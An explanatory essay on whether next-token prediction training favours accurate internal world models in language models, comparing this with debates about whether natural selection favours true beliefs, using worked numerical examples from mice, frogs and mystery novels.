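# Does training on prediction select for accurate beliefs about the world?

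## What is the argument that prediction rewards belief?

Researchers train many AI systems to predict data. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Researchers have trained similar systems to predict moves in board games and the positions of planets. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what such systems learn from this training. Some hold that they learn only statistics about their data. Others hold that good prediction requires accurate information about whatever produced the data, so training on prediction favours systems with something like true beliefs. This second group draws on an old idea that natural selection favours animals with true beliefs because true beliefs help them act.

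### How a network learns to predict

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training improves them by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on an example, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced that error, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next example. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts of geography into the weights.

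In a prediction task, a network is given part of some data and scored on the probability it assigns to the rest. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, from a vocabulary that may contain around 100,000 tokens. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example input "The capital of Germany is". The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a good model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". The model's probability for a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. To write, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

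The score is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a p of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a p of 0.01 costs 4.61. Confident mistakes are therefore very expensive. On average the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really does follow, so bluffing does not pay. Companies usually go on to train a chatbot further, on ratings of its answers, but the argument about prediction and belief concerns this earlier stage.

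Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the". The list for "plays" can take in information from "Mike" and "Trout", but not from the words after it. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final "the" to predict the next word, ideally "Angels", Trout's baseball team.

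The numbers in a network's middle layers are its internal activity, and they come without labels. To find out what information they carry, researchers train probes, which are small models that try to read one chosen property from the activity alone. For example, a researcher might feed a language model true and false sentences, record its activity in one layer, and train a probe to tell from that activity which sentences were true. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries that information, but the network may not use it. The probe's success is therefore not enough to show that the network has a representation, which is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses, and that can be wrong.

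### The case that there is nothing behind the words

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the sceptical view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model's training data contains only the forms. When people talk, they share common ground, intend to communicate something, and keep a rough model of what the other has in mind. A language model's training involves no sharing of thoughts with a listener, so they conclude that its text cannot rest on "any model of the world". They attribute the coherence of that text to its readers, who interpret fluent language as meaningful whether or not anyone meant anything by it. In their view, the system strings together forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

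They also had some evidence. Models of the time did well on tests of language understanding, but careful changes to the test data showed that the models were relying on accidental cues in it.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, approached the question by examining the word "know". Given the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will answer "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to follow that prompt in the public body of human text. The model performs the same task when it continues a sentence about the hobbit Frodo with "the Shire", or "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a human reader, the first answer is a fact about the Moon, the second is a fact about a fictional world, and the third is hardly a fact at all, but these differences play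 no part in the task of generating likely words.

A model may give a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse knowing which words tend to follow others with knowing a fact. For example, someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but they can't know that twinkle twinkle little, because that phrase doesn't state a fact.

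Shanahan also anticipated the reply that gradient descent, in improving predictions, might find internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He answered that these mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sentences the model predicts, because the model has no access to an outside reality to check them against. An encyclopedia contains the knowledge that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but people who say Wikipedia "knew" this don't mean it literally.

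In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejected many readers' interpretation that language models could never have beliefs. He was concerned with when the word "belief" is apt, and wrote that it becomes more apt as engineers add cameras, web search, robot bodies and other ways for a system to find things out and act on them. That position is much milder, but the sentence about mechanisms that cannot be sensitive to truth is a claim about what happens inside a predictor, and Levinstein and Herrmann's reply disputes that claim directly.

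### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann think that both sceptical arguments make the same slip. They start from what a language model puts out, which is tokens, and end with a conclusion about what it can contain. The reply is in prose in their paper, but it breaks down into steps:

1. Training rewards a language model for one thing, giving high probability to the tokens that come next.
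2. A system with a single goal may need other things as means to that goal.
3. Which token comes next often depends on what is true.
4. So a capacity to tell truth from falsehood can be a means to predicting tokens.
5. Where accurate beliefs help a system reach its goal, there is pressure towards having them.
6. So a language model may well track the truth, and the fact that it only predicts tokens is no reason to deny it.

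Step 3 is mostly implicit in their text, and a great deal hangs on it. They spend their effort on steps 2 and 5.

For step 2 they ask the reader to imagine an investor who cares about nothing except the return on her money. It would be silly to conclude that she has no beliefs about companies because all she is doing is maximising profit. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, makes the point exact. An agent picks the act a with the highest expected utility:

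EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

The sum is over the possible states of the world, s. U measures how much the agent wants each outcome, and P is how probable she thinks each state is. Suppose a share gains her 30 dollars if regulators approve a company's new drug and loses her 20 if they don't. If P is the probability she gives to approval, she should buy when 30P − 20(1 − P) is above zero, which means when P is above 40 per cent. So even though her utility function includes only money, her decision depends on how likely she thinks the drug is to be approved.

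The analogy shows that "it only maximises X" doesn't imply "it has no beliefs". It can't show that a predictor does have beliefs, because decision theory describes agents that already have beliefs and desires, and the two sides disagree partly about whether a language model is such an agent.

For step 5, Levinstein and Herrmann turn to natural selection. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau argued that true beliefs have the function of helping us act successfully. W. V. Quine gave an evolutionary version of the argument, saying that creatures that always generalise badly from experience show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die before they can breed. Levinstein and Herrmann are careful not to rely too heavily on this. They cite Stephen Stich, who doubted that selection always favours true beliefs, and formal models in which misperception is an advantage or a creature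 does better not to learn at all. Since selection favours accurate beliefs only in some contexts, they conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Their own attempts to read truth from a model's activity with probes worked poorly, which they attribute to the methods.

Other writers have since drawn the same distinction between a task and the means of doing it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that fact alone does not explain why the baseball model is good on pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking an egg. They also separate the charge that a model merely predicts words from the charge that it merely parrots them, which critics tend to treat as one. A system could predict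 words and also use their meanings, while a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein grant the sceptics that training on text puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. They see an indirect pressure instead, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook.

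*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the evolutionary version of the point. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the training task that nothing like thought happens inside a model. But if what a process selects for does not determine what goes on inside the system it produces, then nobody can infer from the training task that a model tracks the truth either.

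### A murder mystery, in numbers

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). In his example, a model has read a mystery novel up to the point on the last page where the next word is the culprit's name. A very good predictor might narrow the name down to two or three people, and Sutskever thought it could not do so without understanding the book's meaning in depth.

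In a hypothetical case with five suspects, three systems each assign probabilities to the suspects' names. Each system gives the suspect it ranks as most likely a probability equal to how often its top-ranked suspect turns out to be guilty, and splits the rest evenly among the other four.

| How the system picks a favourite | How often it is right | Average loss on the name |
|---|---|---|
| No favourite, equal odds for all five | 20% | 1.61 |
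| Picks the least suspicious character | 70% | 1.03 |
| Keeps track of clues and alibis | 90% | 0.46 |

The system in the bottom row keeps a record of who was where and who had the key, and revises it when somebody gets an alibi in chapter seven. That record is a small world model, a set of internal states that the system uses and that track the hidden situation behind the text and how it changes. Using this record cuts the loss by 1.15 compared with even odds. This is an example of step 3, since the next token depends on the facts of the story and a system that has those facts scores better.

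The middle row is a problem for the argument. "Pick the least suspicious character" is a heuristic, a rule that predicts well on familiar data without tracking what produced the data. A network can use it without keeping track of alibis or the timeline. Once a network has the heuristic, following the plot adds a gain of only 0.57, about half of what it would add without the heuristic. If crime writers were so predictable that the heuristic worked nine times in ten, the gain would be zero, and a network that followed the plot would have the same loss as one that used the heuristic. The selection pressure to track a feature is the accuracy a system loses by not tracking it, and this depends on how well the system could predict by other means.

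Unconventional novels distinguish a system that follows the plot from one that relies on the heuristic. When the clues correctly point to the obvious suspect, the system that follows the plot has a loss of about 0.11. The heuristic gives that suspect a probability of 0.075, for a loss of 2.59. Training therefore favours following the plot if the text includes many such novels, but it doesn't penalise the heuristic if the text includes none. The accidental cues that Bender and colleagues complained about were shortcuts of this kind.

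A theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) bears on how long a model can keep relying on a shortcut. If some test can tell a model's text from real text, its next-token loss can still be reduced. For example, a model might write mysteries that repeatedly convict people with solid alibis. A test that checked the alibis could tell these from real mysteries, so the model's loss could still fall. But the possible improvement may be tiny. If the culprit's name on the last page were the only token affected in a 100,000-token novel, a gain of 0.57 on that token would average about six millionths per token. Following the plot presumably helps predict many other words too, but it is hard to say how many without experiments.

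The facts in this example are facts about the story, and the loss is computed the same way whether a murder is invented or real. If the detective names the wrong person, the model gets a lower loss by predicting that name than by predicting the murderer's.

### Three separate claims

"Prediction rewards belief" packs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

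1. Prediction favours internal states that track the world. This is a claim about the task: a system with such states would get a lower loss than a system without them. The mystery novel suggests that it holds for some data and some rival heuristics, and fails for others.

2. Training finds such states. Gradient descent starts from random weights and improves them by small steps. It could settle on a heuristic even where following the facts would score better, just as a species can go without a useful organ. Levinstein and Herrmann's argument makes success here a live possibility and no more than that.

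3. The states are beliefs. A thermometer tracks the temperature and nobody credits it with an opinion about the weather. In the journal version of their paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann propose that tracking the truth amounts to belief once it guides action. They also answer Shanahan's demand that a believer be able to revise its beliefs: a model changes through gradient descent during training, and afterwards it can still adjust, temporarily, to new information in its input. They admit, though, that they have not fully met the worry about world models. A sceptic can accept that a network tracks something useful and still deny that its internal states are the kind of thing that can be true or false. Their suggestion is to look at the hidden quantities a model uses to make its predictions, as a statistician might estimate the bias of a coin in order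 to predict the tosses, and to ask of each whether it is about the world at all.

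## When does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Levinstein and Herrmann took the idea that selection favours true beliefs from philosophers thinking about animals. Quine made this claim only about generalising from experience. Daniel Dennett made a much stronger claim in 1987, writing that "natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true" (quoted in Nanay 2023, *The selective advantage of representing correctly*).

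Millikan and Papineau tied truth to biological function, which is a weaker claim than Dennett's. For Millikan, the function of an organ is whatever its ancestors did that explains why the organ still exists. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, repeat her example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although almost none of them do. By the same reasoning, true beliefs could exist because they help animals act, even if most of an animal's beliefs were false.

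The dispute is about whether organisms with more accurate methods of forming beliefs leave more offspring. Both sides accept that a single true belief can be fatal. The philosopher Stephen Stich imagined a traveller, Harry, who correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it, and dies when it crashes. But selection depends on what usually happens, so rare cases like this don't count against the view that it favours true beliefs.

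### Unequal costs of error

Stich thought that natural selection often doesn't favour true beliefs. In an example that McKay and Dennett take from his 1990 book, an animal has to judge whether a food is poisonous. If it wrongly judges the food to be poisonous, it misses a meal, but the opposite mistake may kill it. An animal that suspects poison on slight evidence will make more mistakes than one that weighs the evidence carefully, but may still leave more offspring.

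Nanay gives a similar example of two mice, and hypothetical numbers can show when the less accurate mouse has higher fitness. Suppose each mouse hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and a cat makes 20 of them. The jumpy mouse takes every rustle for a cat and runs, while the calm mouse runs only if it smells a cat and sees whiskers. Each false alarm reduces a mouse's fitness by one unit.

| | Jumpy mouse | Calm mouse |
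|---|---|---|
| Cats detected, out of 20 | 20 | 16 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 980 | 10 |
| Rustles it gets wrong | 98% | 1.4% |
| Total loss if a missed cat costs 100 | 980 | 410 |
| Total loss if a missed cat costs 500 | 980 | 2,010 |

In general, over-detection wins when

p × h × M > (1 − p) × a × F

where p is the probability of a cat, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. The other two terms compare the mice: h is the share of cats that only the jumpy mouse detects, and a is the share of harmless rustles that frighten only the jumpy mouse. Here p is 0.02, h is 0.2 and a is about 0.99, so the jumpy mouse wins once a miss costs more than about 243 times as much as a false alarm. That isn't a strange ratio if the miss is fatal and the false alarm is a short run.

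The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that "reliable" has two meanings in cases like this. One is the chance that there is a cat, given that the mouse believes there is, which is 62 per cent for the calm mouse and 2 per cent for the jumpy mouse. The other is the chance that the mouse believes there is a cat, given that there is one, which is 80 per cent for the calm mouse and 100 per cent for the jumpy mouse. A finite animal usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other, and the best balance depends on its food and its predators. Nanay concludes that selection doesn't favour reliable belief in general, in either sense.

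### False beliefs or cautious actions?

The table is based on the assumption that the jumpy mouse believes there is a cat every time it runs. But selection can act only on the running, and a mouse might run without believing there is a cat. McKay and Dennett make this point with the example of a pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing an empty road. She believes only that a car might be coming, and that looking takes almost no effort.

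A third mouse could have accurate beliefs and behave exactly like the jumpy one. When it hears a rustle but finds no smell or whiskers, it puts the chance of a cat at 4 in 974, or about 0.4 per cent. If staying put when there is a cat does 500 units of harm, and running always does 1, then the expected harm of staying put is about 2 units, so the mouse runs. Selection favours running because the harms are unequal, whichever belief leads the mouse to run.

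The accurate mouse also has an advantage when the stakes change. Suppose food becomes scarce and the mouse now loses 5 for each needless run. The accurate mouse stays put unless it both smells a cat and sees whiskers, and loses 2,050 over the 1,000 rustles. The mouse convinced that every rustle is a cat keeps running and loses 4,900. A built-in exaggeration mixes up how likely a danger is with how bad it would be, and works only while the stakes stay the same.

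McKay and Dennett don't think this accounts for every case. Selection can only act on the mutations that occur, so a false belief might sometimes be the only available way to get the right behaviour. They therefore looked for false beliefs that are systematically helpful in themselves, excluding by-products of something else and apparent beliefs that are really cautious policies. They considered delusions and religious beliefs, among others, and concluded that only positive illusions qualified. These are people's overly favourable judgements of themselves and their prospects.

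Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, found another way for mistakes to pay, and theirs doesn't depend on confusing belief with action. They compare two frogs that live among flies and airgun pellets. The safe frog has one category for both, "fly or pellet", and eats whatever falls into it. It never has a false belief. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets, eats what it takes for flies, and sometimes gets it wrong. The risky frog does better when

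c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

Here b is the benefit of eating a fly and c is the harm of eating a pellet. Flies turn up with probability s₁ and pellets with probability s₂, and the frog misidentifies them with probabilities e₁ and e₂ respectively. The left side is the harm the frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the benefit it loses by refusing flies.

Suppose flies appear half the time and pellets 30 per cent of the time, eating a fly does the frog 2 units of good, eating a pellet does it 3 units of harm, and the risky frog misidentifies each of them one time in ten. The safe frog then averages 0.10 per encounter and the risky frog 0.81. Roche and Sober also give an extreme case in which pellets are five times as common as flies and a pellet does forty times as much harm as a fly does good. In that case, the risky frog does better than the safe frog even if it is wrong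 nine times in ten, although a frog that ate neither would do better than both.

Their result counts against the idea that selection minimises false beliefs, but much less against the idea that selection favours tracking the world. In each situation, a frog does at least as well with a true belief as with a false one. In the first example, the risky frog wins because it makes a finer distinction, which lets it know more about what is in front of it but also leads to some mistakes.

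### When is it worth following a cue?

An animal might also do well with no beliefs about its surroundings. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, summarises Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an animal cope with complicated and changeable surroundings. Where the same behaviour works every day, an animal can do without cognition and save the considerable energy it uses. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8 per cent of the fly's energy, according to Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*.

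Sober (1994), in *The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice*, compared an animal that always treats tigers as dangerous with one that first checks a cue, such as whether the tiger is wagging its tail. Godfrey-Smith studied the same choice. At first he treated the cue as fixed and counted only the harm from wrong decisions. In *The signal detection model* (1996), he allowed the animal's cues to improve and added a fitness penalty for the machinery involved.

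The basic condition takes a few lines to derive. Let p be the probability that a tiger is dangerous, M the cost of ignoring a dangerous one and F the cost of running from a harmless one. An animal that never runs loses pM per encounter on average. One that always runs loses (1 − p)F. If the cue is right with probability r for both kinds of tiger, an animal that follows it loses (1 − r) × [pM + (1 − p)F]. This is less than either fixed habit loses when

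r > the larger of pM and (1 − p)F, divided by their sum

| Chance of danger | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Best fixed habit | The cue must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | Either | 50% of the time |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | Always run | 91% |
| 9% | 10 | 1 | Never run, narrowly | 50.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | Never run | 91% |

In the second row, dangerous and harmless tigers are equally common, so the environment is as variable as possible, yet a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time is useless. Failing to run from a dangerous tiger does so much harm that always running is hard to beat. The tigers in the third row are much more predictable, but almost any cue helps, because danger is rare enough to offset the harm it does. A cue's usefulness therefore depends on how close always running and never running are in expected loss. The cue must also reduce the expected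 loss by more than detecting it adds. In the first row, following a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time reduces the loss by 0.3 per encounter, so a sensor that adds more than that isn't worth having.

Turner and colleagues let the sensor and the animal's readiness to flee evolve together. Their prey animal flees when a cue is stronger than some threshold, and it competes with an animal that always flees. They define the complexity of the environment as the expected loss from false alarms divided by the expected loss from misses. When this ratio is 1, both errors matter equally, and when it is near 0, avoiding predators is almost all that matters.

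The first sensors are presumably bad, which makes it unclear how cue-following gets started. The paper's explanation is that bias can make even a poor sensor beneficial. In its main illustration, the complexity is 0.5, because missing every predator would reduce fitness by 10 units and fleeing needlessly every time would reduce it by 5. An unbiased animal with a mediocre sensor, which itself reduces fitness by 1.2 units, makes each kind of error 27 per cent of the time and is 0.3 units worse off than an animal that always flees. An animal with the same sensor but biased towards fleeing has false alarms half the time when no predator is there, but misses only 12 per cent of predators. It is 0.15 units better off than the animal that always flees, even though it is wrong in 40 per cent of all encounters, compared with 27 per cent for the unbiased animal.

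Once animals follow cues, the resources they put into sensors grow with the sum of the losses from the two kinds of error, while their bias grows with the difference between those losses. Deadlier predators can therefore lead to both sharper senses and more needless fleeing. If the animals' sensors are still poor when predators become deadlier, constant fleeing can become the better option, and the animals then stop following cues. The model leaves out learning and treats both traits as genetic, so it describes the evolution of reflexes better than the evolution of beliefs.

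### Behaving as if by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise probabilities when new evidence arrives. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* asks whether selection would favour animals that follow it. In its main example, an animal foraging for food can stay put, climb a tree or flee, with these payoffs in offspring:

| | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
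|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

An alarm signals a predator but not which kind. An animal that always stays put averages a payoff of 5. One that flees at the alarm, to be sure of getting at least 1, averages 5.67. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a snake after an alarm is two thirds, so climbing is then worth 2.67 on average and fleeing 1.33. An animal that climbs at the alarm and otherwise stays put averages 6.33.

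No policy has a higher average payoff than updating by Bayes' rule and then taking the action with the highest expected payoff. A policy's average payoff is the sum, over all possible signals, of each signal's probability times the expected payoff of the animal's response to it. The animal can choose its response to each signal separately, so it maximises the sum by taking the best action for each signal, given the probabilities from Bayes' rule.

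The proof assumes that the average number of offspring is the right measure of success, which requires a large population whose members face separate risks. Animals may face the risk of snakes separately, but a harsh winter affects them all at once. If mild and harsh years are equally common, a type of animal that leaves four offspring in a mild year and none in a harsh one averages two, but the first harsh winter wipes it out. When all the animals face the same risk, selection also works against variation in the number of offspring from year to year, and an animal that departs from Bayes' rule could do better.

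The words "as if" matter even more for the optimists, because an animal with the reflex "climb at the alarm" gets the full 6.33 without representing snakes, leopards or probabilities. It therefore has no beliefs to be true or false.

### When a belief beats a reflex

Spurrett sets out the philosopher Kim Sterelny's account of what would push an animal beyond reflexes. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air, and this works because gusts accompany attackers. Other cues are ambiguous, or other animals fake them. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Cuckoos lay their eggs in reed warblers' nests, and the warblers check an egg's size, colour, shape and timing, and whether a cuckoo has been around. Combining cues like this lets an animal track the thing itself, such as a cuckoo's egg, rather than any one sign of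 it.

Sterelny's second ingredient is having several possible responses. An animal that has noticed a predator might run, keep watch or even approach, depending on its own condition. Sterelny calls internal states belief-like when they combine many cues and serve many actions without being tied to any one. Selection favours such states if the benefit of better control outweighs the drawbacks. The accurate mouse had this kind of advantage in a famine, because the same estimate of danger led it to act differently when it was hungry. Roche and Sober leave desires out of their frog models for simplicity, and point to Christopher Stephens's 2001 study of the division of labour between beliefs and desires.

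Nanay defends the optimistic view for a narrower class of states, those that guide an action while it is under way. To pick up an apple, an animal has to get its position, size and weight roughly right. If it takes an apple on the left to be on the right, it makes a false alarm and a miss at once, so selection can't favour whichever error is less harmful. The animal may correctly grasp something poisonous, but an animal that can't grasp anything starves. This argument is persuasive for the position of an apple but less so for the timing of a threat, which also guides action, since McKay and Dennett cite evidence that people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do.

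A species may not evolve a trait even if the trait would clearly benefit it. Feldman makes this objection to arguments that evolution must have made us rational. Roche and Sober give the example of zebras, which have no machine guns even though these would help them against lions.

The optimistic view therefore holds for animals that meet several conditions. Their circumstances vary enough, relative to the stakes, that no fixed habit does well. Their cues are informative but individually unreliable, and the benefits of combining them outweigh the burden of the machinery required. The same fact bears on several actions whose drawbacks change, so an accurate estimate is more useful than a built-in exaggeration. The necessary mutations must also occur. Such animals are under pressure to form true beliefs about whatever affects what they should do, although the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman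 denies that this pressure leads to an accurate picture of the world.

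## Does selection favour accuracy or only usefulness?

Natural selection acts on perception only through survival and reproduction. Hoffman concludes from this that selection makes perception useful, and that useful perceptions need not resemble the world. He calls this the interface theory of perception, after the computer desktop. Desktop icons help people open and delete files because they hide what goes on inside the machine. *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) points out that the icons' colours, shapes and positions don't generally resemble anything in the hardware or software.

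### One code for two kinds of water

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. To put numbers on this, suppose four kinds of pool are equally common: fresh, slightly salty, quite salty and very salty. Laying eggs earns the frog 10 units of fitness in a slightly salty or quite salty pool, and nothing in the other two.

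A veridical encoding gives different states of the world different internal codes, so this frog would need four. An interface encoding gives two states the same code whenever they have the same payoff, so the frog would need only two, for "good pool" and "bad pool". The frog with two codes can't tell fresh water from very salty water, but it lays its eggs just as successfully as the frog with four. Hoffman and Singh (2012) add that a payoff depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. The code "good pool" therefore reflects the frog as well as the water.

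Accurate perception also takes time and energy. In one game that Mark and colleagues analyse, an agent chooses among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. One type of agent sees the exact amounts. The other sees only green for amounts above a threshold and red for the rest. By their formula, the two-colour agent averages 69.7 units if it chooses first and its threshold is 58. An agent with exact vision would average 75.5 if it chose first, and one choosing at random would average 50.5. The advantage of exact vision is therefore only 5.8 units, and an agent that uses up more than that to see exactly loses. In the game, the agent with exact vision also has to choose second, because looking takes it longer.

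The two-colour agent still correctly perceives whether there is a lot of food. Mark and colleagues also studied strategies that didn't have to preserve the order of amounts, and found that these could drive the more truthful strategies to extinction.

### Does fitness beat truth?

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) turns this argument into a theorem. It compares two ways of using an ambiguous perception. An animal with the truth strategy works out which state of the world is most probable and acts as though that state were certain. An animal with the fitness strategy averages each option's payoff over all the states that could have caused the perception, and takes the option with the highest average. The fitness strategy never does worse on average, and it usually does better.

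Suppose that 40 per cent of cloudy pools have ideal water, 30 per cent are too fresh and 30 per cent are too salty. A frog gets 10 units for laying its eggs in ideal water, nothing if the water is too fresh or too salty, and always 6 in a clear pool. A frog with the truth strategy assumes that a cloudy pool is ideal, since that is its most probable state, so it chooses the cloudy pool over a clear one and averages 4 units. A frog with the fitness strategy chooses the clear pool and gets 6.

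The first frog loses because it ignores its own uncertainty. A frog that kept track of all three probabilities would also value the cloudy pool at 4 and choose the clear one. It would have a more accurate view of the cloudy pool than the first frog, which was sure the pool was ideal. The best forager in the snakes and leopards example also worked out accurate probabilities and then chose the best average payoff. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a poor argument against forming accurate beliefs about the world.

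Hoffman draws a much stronger conclusion in his handbook chapter on the interface theory, that current models of perception are wrong to assume that space, time and shape are appropriate terms for describing objective reality. This doesn't follow, because even if selection doesn't reward true perceptions of shape, they might be true as a by-product of something else. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only when an animal has very few actions to choose from, and that an animal controlling its limbs has so many that it needs an accurate model of the space around it.

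### What happens when the frog gets hungry?

The examples so far involve one goal at a time. Berke and colleagues give the frog a second goal, which is to eat fly larvae, and the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog that sees pools only as good or bad for eggs can't find these larvae, because fresh and very salty pools look the same to it. Hoffman and Singh had considered multiple goals in 2012 and saw "no principled reason why" serving more of them would make perception truer, but they left the question open until somebody had built detailed models.

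Berke and colleagues tested this by simulating evolution. Their simulated animals see each of eleven amounts of a resource as either red or green. Each simulation starts with 1,000 animals, each with a random assignment of colours to amounts, and runs for 1,500 generations. In every round, an animal faces between two and eleven of the amounts, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff, and takes something of that colour. After 100 rounds, the animals reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and the colour assigned to each amount has a 0.1 per cent chance of switching in the offspring.

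A task in these simulations is a rule that assigns a payoff to each amount. The researchers left out tasks on which more was always better or always worse, since an interface for such a task would keep the amounts in order anyway. They varied the number of goals by drawing each round's task from a pool of 1 to 2,000 tasks. An animal always knows the current task and can change its preferred colour, but it can't change which amounts look red.

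An animal with two colours for eleven amounts cannot have a separate code for each amount. Berke and colleagues therefore use "veridical" in a weaker sense, for a colouring in which a single boundary separates all the reds from all the greens. Only about 1 per cent of the possible colourings are like this. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each pool size.

| Tasks in the pool | Simulations in which the commonest colouring was veridical |
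|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Most of the 8 per cent in the top row arose because the valuable amounts happened to lie at one end of the scale. With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of all the animals in the final generation divided the scale as evenly as possible, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other.

The variety of the tasks matters as well as their number. In a second set of simulations, the animals had only two tasks, and the overlap between the two payoff curves varied. Veridical colourings won in about 10 per cent of simulations when the curves were nearly identical, in 91 per cent when they overlapped by about half, and in all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth.

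These results depend on neighbouring amounts having similar payoffs, so the order that evolves in the animals' perception is already present in the tasks. If payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no colouring to do better than any other.

### The error from merging two states

Berke and colleagues had simulations but no proof. Dalla Riva proved a general result about systems that use one encoding for many tasks in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026). His model has a finite number of world states, each with a probability, and an encoding that assigns a code to each state. A task f gives each state a number, such as the payoff of laying eggs there, and tasks are drawn from a probability distribution. The system sees only the code and has to estimate the number. It may use the code differently for each task, but the encoding stays fixed.

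The best estimate for a code is the average of f over the states that share it. The remaining error, measured as the average squared difference, is the variance of f among those states. The variance of a group can be written as a sum over pairs of its members, so the total error is also a sum over pairs:

error = Σ P(a) × P(b) × D(a, b) / P(code)

The sum runs over every pair of states, a and b, that share a code. P(code) is the total probability of the states with that code. D(a, b) is the average of (f(a) − f(b))² over the tasks, so it measures how much the difference between the two states matters for the tasks.

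Dalla Riva says that the tasks separate two states if D is above zero, meaning that there is a positive probability of a task giving the states different values. No term in the sum can be negative, so the error is zero only if D is zero for every pair of states that share a code. A system with enough codes therefore minimises its error by keeping every distinction that its tasks depend on, and it can drop all the others without increasing the error.

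For example, suppose the frog with four pools lays eggs and hunts larvae equally often, and hunting earns 10 units in a fresh pool and nothing elsewhere.

| | Fresh | Slightly salty | Quite salty | Very salty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hunting larvae | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For fresh and very salty pools, the squared difference is 0 for eggs and 100 for larvae, so D is 50. Each pool has a probability of 1/4, and the code they share has a probability of 1/2. Merging the two pools therefore adds 1/4 × 1/4 × 50 ÷ 1/2, or 6.25, to the error. The same calculation gives the error for other encodings.

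| Pools that share a code | Codes used | Error with eggs only | Error with both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh with very salty, slightly with quite salty | 2 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Fresh with slightly salty, quite with very salty | 2 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Slightly with quite salty | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When eggs are the only task, the veridical encoding in the first row and the interface encoding in the second both have no error. This is Hoffman's case, although under the theorem the two encodings only tie. The interface encoding is strictly better if extra codes are a burden or if the frog has room for only two, since every other way of dividing the pools between two codes leads to errors.

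With both tasks, the frog needs a third code. But it can still treat slightly salty and quite salty pools as the same, because neither task depends on the difference. Dalla Riva calls such an encoding ecologically veridical. It is accurate relative to the tasks, and a frog with other tasks would need other distinctions. For example, if slightly salty pools had some larvae and gave the frog 5 units, the frog would need all four codes.

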